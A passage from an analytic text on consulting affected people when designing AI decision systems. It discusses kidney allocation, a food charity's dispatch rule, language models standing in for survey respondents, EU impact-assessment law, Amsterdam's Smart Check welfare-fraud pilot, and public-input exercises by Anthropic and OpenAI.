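The rule therefore spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, without making journeys longer. Choosing recipients at random would have spread it more evenly still, with a Gini index of 32, but would not have favoured poor areas.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from consulting people. The dispatchers had not intended such an uneven distribution, which arose partly because they remembered organisations they had used recently. Software that consistently applied the three staff members' stated priorities might have corrected much of the unevenness. The researchers compared the combined rule with past decisions and with random choice, but not with a rule built from the staff's models alone. A replay also can't show whether a food pantry would have accepted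 the donation or a volunteer would have made the trip.

Consultation also had benefits that don't depend on the replay. Staff discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour larger organisations. They had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but several didn't. Participants generally trusted the rule more because they had helped make it, but one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

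The design kept a dispatcher in charge. The software listed the top twelve organisations with their Borda scores and showed how each group had ranked them. Participants liked having a dispatcher in charge because dispatchers know things that aren't included in the software's features, such as which organisation makes peach pies.

The project built on *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which had applied a similar method to data from the Moral Machine. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that the parts of an AI system supplied by many contributors could vote on decisions in the same way, though the paper does not test this.

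### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, each patient has a friend or relative who is willing to donate a kidney but medically incompatible. Two such pairs can swap donors, and larger groups can trade in a cycle. Software searches for the set of swaps that gives the most people a transplant.

Sometimes several sets of swaps would each give kidneys to the largest possible number of patients. Suppose one patient with blood type A has a donor of type B, and two patients with type B each have a donor of type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, but not with both. Two people get a kidney whichever swap goes ahead, so a standard program picks the swap arbitrarily. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) uses the public's judgements to break such ties.

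The researchers began by asking 100 people online to name four features of patients that ought to affect who gets a kidney and four that ought not to. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the researchers had given it as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. Only 18 people said dependants should count, so the researchers dropped that feature. However, people had to think of the features themselves, and more might have approved of dependants if asked directly.

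Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk once a month or five times a day before their diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. People chose the otherwise healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94% of the comparisons that included that patient, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission in 6.4%. Freedman and colleagues fitted one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's answers, so a participant with unusual views had no separate model that could be used to cast a vote on their behalf.

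The resulting scores ran from 1 for the most popular patient down to 0.003 for the least. Every question compared one patient with one other, so it would be a serious mistake to treat the scores as the value of saving each patient. The healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank scored 0.07, so a program that added up scores would save one patient of the top type rather than fourteen of these 70-year-olds, a preference participants had never expressed.

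Freedman and colleagues avoided the problem by running the program twice. The first run counts every patient equally and finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q. The second run maximises the total score of the patients who get a kidney, but considers only solutions with at least Q transplants. The public's preferences can therefore affect which patients receive kidneys but cannot reduce the number who do.

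The researchers then simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62% of patients found a match with or without the public's scores. Under the standard program, every type of patient matched at about that rate. When the program used the scores to break ties, the type the public scored highest found a match nearly twice as often as the type it scored lowest. Almost all of the change fell on pairs who were already hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. An elderly heavy drinker with type O blood would lose a good part of their chance of a transplant, even though the scores only break ties.

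Replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order made little difference to who got a kidney. For breaking ties, getting the order right therefore matters much more than estimating the exact weights. The researchers describe the project as a demonstration and do not recommend using their scores. They say a real exchange would need to involve medical experts, patients, donors and surgeons, and to distinguish more than two ages.

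### The US network's public exercise

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating organs from dead donors in the United States, has consulted people about an actual allocation rule. It sorts kidney candidates into classes with hard boundaries, so a candidate can lose priority because their transplant hospital is just outside a circle around the donor's hospital. Under a planned replacement called "continuous distribution", each candidate would get a single score, the sum of their points for several attributes. The network has to decide how much each attribute should contribute.

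*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports the results of an exercise, open to anyone interested between January and March 2022, in which participants compared eight attributes in pairs. They rated how much more important one attribute was than another, from 1 for equal to 9 for extremely important. If someone rates urgency three times as important as waiting time, and waiting time twice as important as distance, then urgency should be six times as important as distance. People's ratings are rarely this consistent, so the method calculates the weights that best fit them.

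Of the exercise's 431 participants, 65% worked in transplant hospitals, 10% were patients, and 1% were members of the general public or "other". Medical urgency ranked first and ease of transport last. Because hospital staff dominated the overall results, the network also calculated results that weighted six groups equally. Larkin warned the kidney committee that the exercise was not a public opinion survey. The committee was to consider the results alongside its own priorities and the law.

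The exercise described each attribute through an example, which makes the weights harder to interpret. "Medical urgency" meant a patient who could no longer have dialysis and would probably die without a transplant. "Waiting time" meant a wait of ten to fifteen years. Someone who puts urgency first based on these descriptions might not give priority to a patient who is only somewhat sicker than another. As one participant noted, patients without access to dialysis are rare, so even a very large weight for urgency would change few decisions.

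The committee needed simulations to see what effects a set of weights would have. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a program that cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds. The committee could then compare thousands of possible rules by their results. Results seem a better basis for a decision than weights alone, because people may endorse a weight and then object to who loses a transplant because of it.

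The committee had planned to publish proposals in 2023, but OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) describes a project still in development. Much of the discussion is now about kidneys that go unused and kidneys that bypass the official order. The weights in an allocation rule have no effect on kidneys that bypass it. Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, reports that 4,595 kidneys went to patients out of sequence in 2024, at least ten times as many as in 2020.

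In September 2025, when the network still ranked kidney candidates by class, its kidney committee discussed a plan for donors with several usable organs, according to minutes from OPTN (2025). In an earlier exercise on values by another committee, severity of illness and access to transplants came ahead of long-term survival. These priorities did not settle the details. One member wanted to reserve one of each donor's two kidneys for patients who needed only a kidney, and another called that arbitrary. The chair called it "an impossible task" to decide which class of patient mattered more.

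The network already uses a continuous score for lungs, and that rule also remained open to change after consultation. In November 2025, the network's board changed it by emergency action after a federal directive, with public comment to follow (OPTN, 2026).

### When people have no fixed weights

All these projects assume that people have fairly stable priorities that a model can recover from their choices. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) examined that assumption by interviewing 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. Participants discussed which features mattered, chose between the two patients in each of three pairs and explained their reasons.

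Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple sum of weights can't represent. One thought it mattered whether a patient had dependants but not how many, since losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. In the invented model above, going from one dependant to three adds 0.6 to the score, as much as being 15 years younger, but for this participant it should add nothing. Others ignored waiting time until it reached about five years, when they understood the risk of dying on dialysis to be serious. Some counted dependants only if the patient was young, so the weight of one feature depended on another.

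A modeller who knows about a threshold can include it, for example by replacing the number of dependants with a yes-or-no feature. Discovering every participant's thresholds from 40 or 50 choices is difficult, whereas a participant may state one in a single sentence during an interview.

People can also give a feature the same weight for different reasons. Some participants held heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they thought the patient was partly to blame for the illness. Both groups' choices might produce a weight of −0.8. If the patient has since stopped drinking for good, the first group has much less reason to count the past drinking, but the second may not change its view. A designer couldn't tell from the choices alone how to treat patients who have stopped drinking.

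Four participants changed their views during the interview. One had said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of some of their judgements, and several said that more information might change their decision. Keswani and colleagues chose two of their three pairs from a study by Boerstler and others, in which many people answered the same pair differently on different occasions. They did so more often for pairs they found difficult.

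An interview study of 20 people can't establish how common any of this is, and talking to a researcher may have prompted some of the changes. Simple models also predict many choices fairly well. In the food project, Lee and colleagues found that a weighted sum was more accurate than neural networks or decision trees. But the fitted models matched between 56% and 94% of new answers, depending on the participant, so for one volunteer the model was barely better than chance.

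Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should also reach its answers in a way that resembles people's reasoning, because otherwise people may not trust it. Thirteen of their participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted cautious use with substantial human oversight. Predicting most choices correctly may be enough when a dispatcher is choosing a food pantry. In kidney allocation, though, the cases that a weighted sum gets wrong are likely to be the unusual ones, in which a patient has most reason to ask for an explanation.

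### Language models in place of stakeholders

Because consulting people takes so long, an institution might ask a language model instead. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the choices that people had faced in earlier studies, including the 28 pairs from the kidney exchange project. The models agreed with people when one patient was better placed in every respect. They also agreed on which two of the eight patients ranked highest and which two lowest.

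People and the models differed when some features favoured one patient and some favoured the other. People in the kidney exchange study generally cared more about age than about drinking, but sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of other features. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. When two patients differed only in their number of dependants, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer, whereas most people chose the one with more.

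The models also gave much less varied answers. Across 14 pairs, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers, depending on the model. People regularly chose to flip a coin when the researchers offered that option, but the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option as "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference overall.

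Companies have since replaced most of these models, and newer ones may weigh the features differently. The comparison also doesn't show that the models' priorities were worse, because the volunteers who gave the human answers had no special claim to be right. But an institution that consulted one of these models instead of the public would have received a confident answer and no sign that many people disagreed with it.

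Light fine-tuning made language models better at predicting people's choices. The researchers trained small additions to four open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people, then tested them on the same people's other choices. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, or from 45% to 66% when flipping a coin was an option. On this narrow task, a simple decision tree trained on the same choices did about as well.

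Fine-tuning also taught the models to choose the coin, but often in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin. They had learned roughly how often people hesitate, but not why. The training data still had to come from people, so this method reduces the amount of consultation needed but can't replace it.

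### Repeated questions, indecision and argument

Researchers could deal with unstable answers by showing people some of the same pairs again a few weeks later and giving less weight to choices that change. This works if the changes are random. If someone has changed her mind for a reason, as the participant who reconsidered working hours did, the later answer may be better and should replace the earlier one. Researchers would therefore need to ask why an answer had changed. In the food project, 13 participants answered further questions after writing their own rules, and the researchers retrained their models on the new answers. But repetition is demanding, and eight of the original 23 participants left that project before the end, mostly because their jobs or schedules had changed.

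Surveys can also let people decline to choose, as long as researchers find out why they declined. In *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news article (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini suggests that people may flip a coin because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome. Others may think that both patients have an equal claim, or that they haven't been told enough to decide. If most people think the claims are equal, using a lottery would respect their view. If they want more information, somebody should try to find it. If they just don't want the responsibility, researchers can learn little about either patient from their answer.

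A rule can also allow for indecision by requiring a lottery whenever the predicted probability of choosing one patient is between 0.4 and 0.6. In the first example, the probability of choosing the 30-year-old is 0.35, just outside that range, so the 50-year-old would get the kidney. With a range from 0.3 to 0.7, the 30-year-old would have an even chance. The width of the range is another moral choice, but people can see it and dispute it.

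In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) propose replacing votes with arguments. In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal and must decide whether to tell the police. The family argues that telling the parents is enough, the manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy, and the law requires a report. The teenager objects that medical use would not be illegal, but the home's sensors indicate that the use is recreational, which defeats this objection.

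The program then looks for sets whose arguments do not conflict with one another and can answer every attack from outside. It finds two sets, one containing the legal argument for calling the police and the other containing the family's and the manufacturer's arguments against it. To choose between them, the program uses a ranking of the values behind the arguments, with legality at the top and health at the bottom. If it compares the most important value in each set, legality wins and the home calls the police. If it compares the least important value, the sets tie because both appeal to health.

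This method handles reasons better than a vote does because it keeps them separate. In a kidney case, someone might argue that a patient's drinking would damage the new organ, or that she was to blame for her illness. Evidence that she had been sober for three years could defeat the first argument but not the second, so people could still debate whether blame should count at all. A single weight on drinking, such as −0.8, would combine the two arguments.

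However, people cannot settle every disagreement by argument. If the family ranked its own autonomy above legality, comparing the most important values would lead to a decision not to involve the police. Liao and colleagues assume that somebody has already supplied the ranking. A transplant network would have to get one from patients, doctors and the public, who would probably rank the values differently, so it would again need an aggregation rule.

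## Who is consulted and what their answers can change

The weights in the US transplant network's exercise on kidney allocation might have been quite different if patients had outnumbered hospital staff. Before an institution builds a rule from people's judgements, it therefore has to decide whom to ask and how much of the rule their answers can change.

### Finding the people affected

A designer can find many of these people by tracing the effects of one verdict. Suppose the employer in the earlier example uses model P to screen misconduct complaints. The model flags a cleaner's complaint about her supervisor, and an investigator acts on the flag. The verdict describes the supervisor's conduct, but it also determines whether anyone looks into what the cleaner reported. Colleagues may have to give evidence, and staff who hear how the case ended may use that to decide whether to report anything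 themselves.

A designer who starts from complaints when looking for affected people will miss agency workers who can't access the complaints form and anyone who kept quiet for fear of losing their job. The designer has to look for them separately, for example by asking the union or checking which departments have surprisingly few complaints.

Value sensitive design, an approach that Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed since the 1990s, asks designers to consider both direct and indirect stakeholders. Direct stakeholders, such as the investigator, use the technology or its output. Indirect stakeholders, such as the supervisor, are affected without using it. The word "indirect" is a little misleading, because the supervisor could lose his job over software he has never seen, while the investigator risks very little. A supplier that consults only its customers will hear mostly from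 people like the investigator.

The list of affected people can grow very long. Leslie (2019) points out in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for public bodies, that every AI project affects people, at least by diverting money and other resources from something else. By that standard, the employer should also consider the staff who would have benefited from hiring another investigator. Leslie suggests matching the effort to the stakes. Consultation can sensibly begin with the people who could lose most and cannot avoid the system.

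### People who cannot answer

Some of the people most affected can't take part, so somebody has to speak for them.

Designers can often ask children directly, and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form their own views a right to express them on matters that affect them. Parents usually speak for younger children, but they are poor proxies when the system assesses reports of neglect, because a report may be about them. Adults who were in care as children would know more about how a wrong decision affects a child, although their experience may be decades old.

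A hospital could consult people who have recovered from intensive care in place of patients who have lost the capacity to decide. Such a panel is biased towards continuing treatment, because it includes survivors, many of whom will be glad that doctors continued, and nobody who died after weeks of treatment they would have refused. Bereaved relatives can partly fill that gap, as can people in the early stages of dementia, who can still say what they would want later.

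Nobody knows who will be using or living with a system in ten years. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions, but even the commissioner has to guess what later generations will care about. Giving the system an expiry date is a simpler protection, because the institution then has to consult people again before it can keep using the system.

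Enemies in war are the hardest case, because an army that used software to judge whether an attack would be acceptable couldn't invite the people it might attack to comment on the design. Those people still have claims on the design, because the laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Many states have also accepted a duty to review the legality of new weapons. Military lawyers usually do these reviews, so the people protecting the enemy's interests work for the other side. Humanitarian organisations are more independent, but they rarely see classified systems.

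When a proxy stands to gain from a particular answer, someone with nothing to gain from it needs to check what the proxy says. At a minimum, the institution should record who spoke for whom and what reasons they gave, so that others can object.

### How much influence people have

Institutions use the word "consultation" for very different amounts of power.

| What people do | Example | What they can change |
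|---|---|---|
| Supply data | Crowdworkers judged the situations that trained Delphi | The model's verdicts, without knowing which ones |
| Comment on a draft | Amsterdam presented Smart Check to benefit recipients | Whatever the city agrees to change |
| Set the criteria | A food charity's staff, volunteers, donors and recipients gave weights to need and distance | The rule, within the features on offer |
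| Block the system | German works councils have to agree to software that monitors employees | Whether the employer can use it |

The German veto is not absolute, because a conciliation board decides when the two sides can't agree, but it still gives employees much more bargaining power than a right to comment would. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein set out a similar scale for city planning, with eight rungs from manipulation up to citizen control. She argued that participation is an empty exercise for people without power if it gives them none.

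More influence isn't always better, though. If employees accused of misconduct could veto the screening of complaints, they could protect themselves in ways that harm the people complaining about them. A veto is easiest to justify when its holders would suffer most of the harm and using it would not leave anyone else worse off. When people's interests conflict, as they do in kidney allocation, it makes more sense for them to set the criteria together.

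The institution also needs to tell people in advance which kind of influence they will have. Someone who thinks she is deciding whether a system should exist will feel cheated if she learns she was only helping to choose its variables.

### What impact assessments require

European law asks institutions to think about the people affected more often than it requires them to ask those people anything.

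Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The requirement covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how the organisation will use the system, how often and for how long, as well as which groups the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The organisation must then notify the regulator of the results.

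Article 27 does not require the organisation to speak to the groups it lists. Recital 96 of the Act says only that organisations could, where appropriate, involve representatives of those groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring most organisations to involve representatives as far as possible and give them six weeks to respond, but the final law left this out. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the Article 27 duty begins in December 2027, along with the other postponed duties.

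A private employer that screens complaints would generally fall outside Article 27. The Act will require it to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, but this duty does not include asking for their views.

When an organisation has to carry out a data protection impact assessment, the GDPR requires it to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives where appropriate. The organisation makes the first judgement about when consultation is appropriate, and it can cite commercial interests or security to limit the consultation.

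The most detailed European guidance is HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in November 2024. Its four main parts are an analysis of the context, a process for engaging stakeholders, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan for reducing them. To engage stakeholders, a project team identifies the people affected and considers how its own members' backgrounds could limit what they notice. It then decides what the engagement is for and chooses a suitable method. HUDERIA is not legally binding, so a benefits office could skip these steps without breaking the law.

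### What recipients changed in Smart Check

Smart Check predicted which benefit applications needed investigation. It did not make moral judgements, but it is one of the best-documented cases of a public body consulting people about an AI system that would assess them.

The model calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information about each applicant, including their assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city used a type of model that shows how each piece of information contributes to the score. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee would check the flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision. An investigation was a burden in itself, because officials could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of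 the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to figures a city adviser gave the journalists for the Pulitzer Center article. The city hoped Smart Check would help it carry out fewer investigations and choose them better.

City staff began designing the system in 2019. In autumn 2021 they presented it to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. The city's own account, published on openresearch.amsterdam, records three objections. The council thought it discriminatory to treat year of birth and some other characteristics as signs of risk. It thought processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. It also objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

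The city removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But it carried on, and the council stopped taking part. The objection about democratic control had little effect. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to begin.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have approved Smart Check, because he thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. They had good reason to be afraid, since the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after officials using a risk-profiling algorithm wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Three meetings in Amsterdam did not make benefit recipients trust the system, though the Max Planck Society article on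 recipients' distrust of AI may well be right that developers should involve vulnerable groups.

The council had already withdrawn when the city ran its first model in May 2022 and found the bias against migrants described earlier. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. To correct a bias, the city had to decide what equal treatment meant. The figures below come from the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as given in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

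| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Chance of a flag for someone who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |

On three of these measures non-Dutch applicants did worse, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the number of people wrongly flagged per 1,000 applicants in each group. It reasoned that needless investigations do real harm, so no group should suffer more of them than another. That reason is humane, but another choice would also have been defensible. When groups differ in how many of their applications need investigation, making one measure more equal tends to make others less equal. Lighthouse Reports found that the city's correction widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong.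 The correction also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

Choosing among these measures is a moral decision, and people who have been investigated know from experience the harm it can do. They might have preferred the city's measure, or they might have cared most about the chance that someone who had done nothing wrong would be flagged, since that was the risk an honest applicant faced. But by this stage the city was choosing without the Participation Council.

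Accounts of the 2023 pilot disagree. The city reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. As described earlier, Lighthouse Reports found that the model flagged too many applications and showed a new bias against women, who were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse also states that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could not compare the two methods during the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center article, however, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse's findings are more convincing because they rest on results for each group that the city itself supplied.

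The threshold was probably part of the problem. More than half of the applications used in training had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, though it might not have removed the bias.

Rutger Groot Wassink, a city official, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed with his decision in April 2024. De Koning's team had wanted about another year to improve the model.

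According to the city, citizen participation played a crucial role in developing Smart Check. Recipients did get variables removed, which is a real achievement for an advisory body. Their main advice, to stop, had no visible effect for 20 months, until the pilot had failed. Groot Wassink later said that he would have struggled to justify an enormously biased model to his critics, so the opposition may have helped by making a bad result politically harder to defend. But the Participation Council had also objected to the loss of privacy from scoring everyone, and that objection would have stood even if the pilot had succeeded.

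The consultation started from the city's proposal, so it left little room for recipients' own priorities. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the council, wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the constant demands for documents and officials' distrust of recipients. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. When the city's tests showed that caseworkers were biased too, van der Vliet said recipients had always known the existing process was discriminatory.

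Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The city planned to consult organisations representing recipients until it had a replacement. The decision does not mention Smart Check, but it means the council will not be able to examine the report on caseworkers' bias, which the city has repeatedly postponed.

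### Public input to general-purpose models

Amsterdam knew whose applications Smart Check would score. A general-purpose language model, however, has no single setting, and almost anyone could use it or be the subject of its advice. Companies have therefore tried asking samples of the public how such a model should behave in every setting.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the most complete attempt to consult the public, by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. It builds on constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares possible answers against written principles and learns to produce the ones that fit better. Anthropic normally writes the principles, but here 1,002 US adults helped write them. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not track race. The researchers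 also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because such people had produced poor data in a trial run. This excluded some people whom the system could still affect, since a user may ask a chatbot about a colleague or partner who has never heard of one.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers started it off with 21 statements, and participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. After removing duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or unintelligible, the researchers had 275 left. Software then sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement s by its "group-aware consensus":

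GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

The score is the estimated share of group A that agrees multiplied by the share of group B that agrees, so a statement that most people like can still score low. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement with 95% support in A and 60% in B would have 83% support overall but score only 0.57, while one with 86% support in both groups would score 0.74. Only the second would pass the cut-off of about 0.72, which the researchers chose so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

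About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. They did equally well at mathematics and general knowledge, and people who compared them found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The model with the public's constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard test. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the new principle on accessibility.

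The public's model was also 2 to 3 percentage points worse at reproducing Americans' political opinions, whether conservative or liberal. It declined to give political opinions more often, which is consistent with the participants' request for an impartial assistant. People's opinions on a question can differ from what they want a machine to say about it, so a survey of opinions is a poor substitute for asking how the system should behave.

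Participants voted on each principle separately, so the study leaves the hardest part of moral judgement, choosing between conflicting principles, to the model. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. In response to a complaint about a shopper with too many items in the express checkout line, the public's model suggested giving people the benefit of the doubt. That seems fair to the absent shopper, but a few such examples don't show how the model would handle a serious dispute.

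The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

OpenAI started with an existing document, the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible replies and explained their choices. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's views, because the model had already learned from data about human preferences. Most disagreements concerned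 political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went through internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the main results. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support from participants, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also postponed a decision on allowing erotica for consenting adults, which participants had supported.

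OpenAI distinguishes clarifications, where people want what the document already intended, from changes of principle. The adopted change that LLMBase describes was a clarification. Where participants wanted something different, on tailored political content and erotica, OpenAI refused or deferred the change. This suggests that the public influenced the wording more than the policy. But OpenAI had a serious reason for refusing tailored political content. A participant looking at a single persuasive message might reasonably find it harmless, but could not judge from the survey how a million such messages would affect an election.

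Public input seems to have played a limited part in the companies' 2026 guidance. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in public feedback such as the 2025 exercise, but the company still decides what goes into the document. Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026. Company staff wrote it with comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, and it did not come from a public vote.

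Exercises like these can set a model's defaults, but they can't replace consultation where people use it. For example, neither sample had any special connection with intensive care, so a hospital that wants to use the model there would still need to ask its own patients and staff.

### Criticisms of consultation

Critics have long complained that consultation can serve as cover for a decision already made. Mona Sloane and her colleagues called this "participation-washing" in 2020. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register shows how easily this could happen. It lists the city's impact assessments and the system's expected benefits, but does not mention that the Participation Council had advised against the system. A resident reading the entry would think the process was careful and met no serious opposition. Institutions can reduce this problem by publishing what people asked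 for and explaining any refusals. OpenAI did better by releasing the participants' answers and acknowledging that it had not adopted some of their proposals.

Consultation also takes work, and institutions don't always pay for it. Reading technical documents and attending meetings is hardest for people who work long hours or have little money, and they are often the people a benefits system affects most. Amsterdam gave council members an allowance. Payment makes it easier for people with little free time to take part, but it comes from the institution whose plans the members are judging, so they should receive the same amount whatever they conclude.

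Much of the damage in Amsterdam came from consulting recipients too late. They first saw the project when it was about two years old and the city had already committed staff and money to it. Late consultation is usually defended on the grounds that people can't comment usefully on something that doesn't exist yet. This is partly right, since the Participation Council could object to year of birth only because the city had a list of variables to show it. Consulting twice, first about the problem and then about the design, would solve this. The first round costs very little compared with what Amsterdam spent on a system it abandoned.

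Experts usually choose the questions as well. OpenAI selected the prompts and wrote or generated the replies that participants ranked. In the Anthropic experiment, participants added so many statements of their own that the researchers' opening examples probably made little difference to the result. But the researchers also removed statements they considered irrelevant, including "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no means of reporting anything. AI agents can now send emails, so the public's view on this would be very useful. It would be safer to keep such statements and mark them as impossible for now.

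A vote can also let a majority overrule the people with most at stake. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes this criticism of Collective Constitutional AI, which it describes as a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus partly answers the criticism, because it can block a statement that a large minority dislikes. But it protects only groups that the software identifies from voting patterns, and there were two. Suppose disabled people made up 14% of each group and all of them rejected a statement that everybody else supported. The statement would score 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74, and would enter the constitution. In the actual vote, the majority supported accessibility, but disabled people were relying on other people's goodwill. If a principle mainly affects one group, it would be fairer to ask that group separately and to require a published reason for overruling it.

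The criticisms so far assume that somebody consulted the people affected. Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026), in *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, reviewed 112 papers on AI agents for purposes such as public health, disaster response and government. They did not count how many projects involved affected people, but some of their figures give an indication. Only 11 of the papers mainly reported a study with users, and 5 reported a field study. In 82 papers, the title and abstract named no place where the system would operate, not even a region. None of the 47 papers on institutions and social policy named a particular country, city or population.

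Language models did much of the sorting using only titles and abstracts, so the review may have missed consultation described in the full papers. A study with users isn't necessarily consultation, since people can test a finished product without having any say in whether it should exist. Even so, researchers who haven't decided where a system will be used can't have asked the people it would affect there. Nemkova and colleagues recommend involving those people before the main design choices are made, and giving them a role in deciding whether to build the system.
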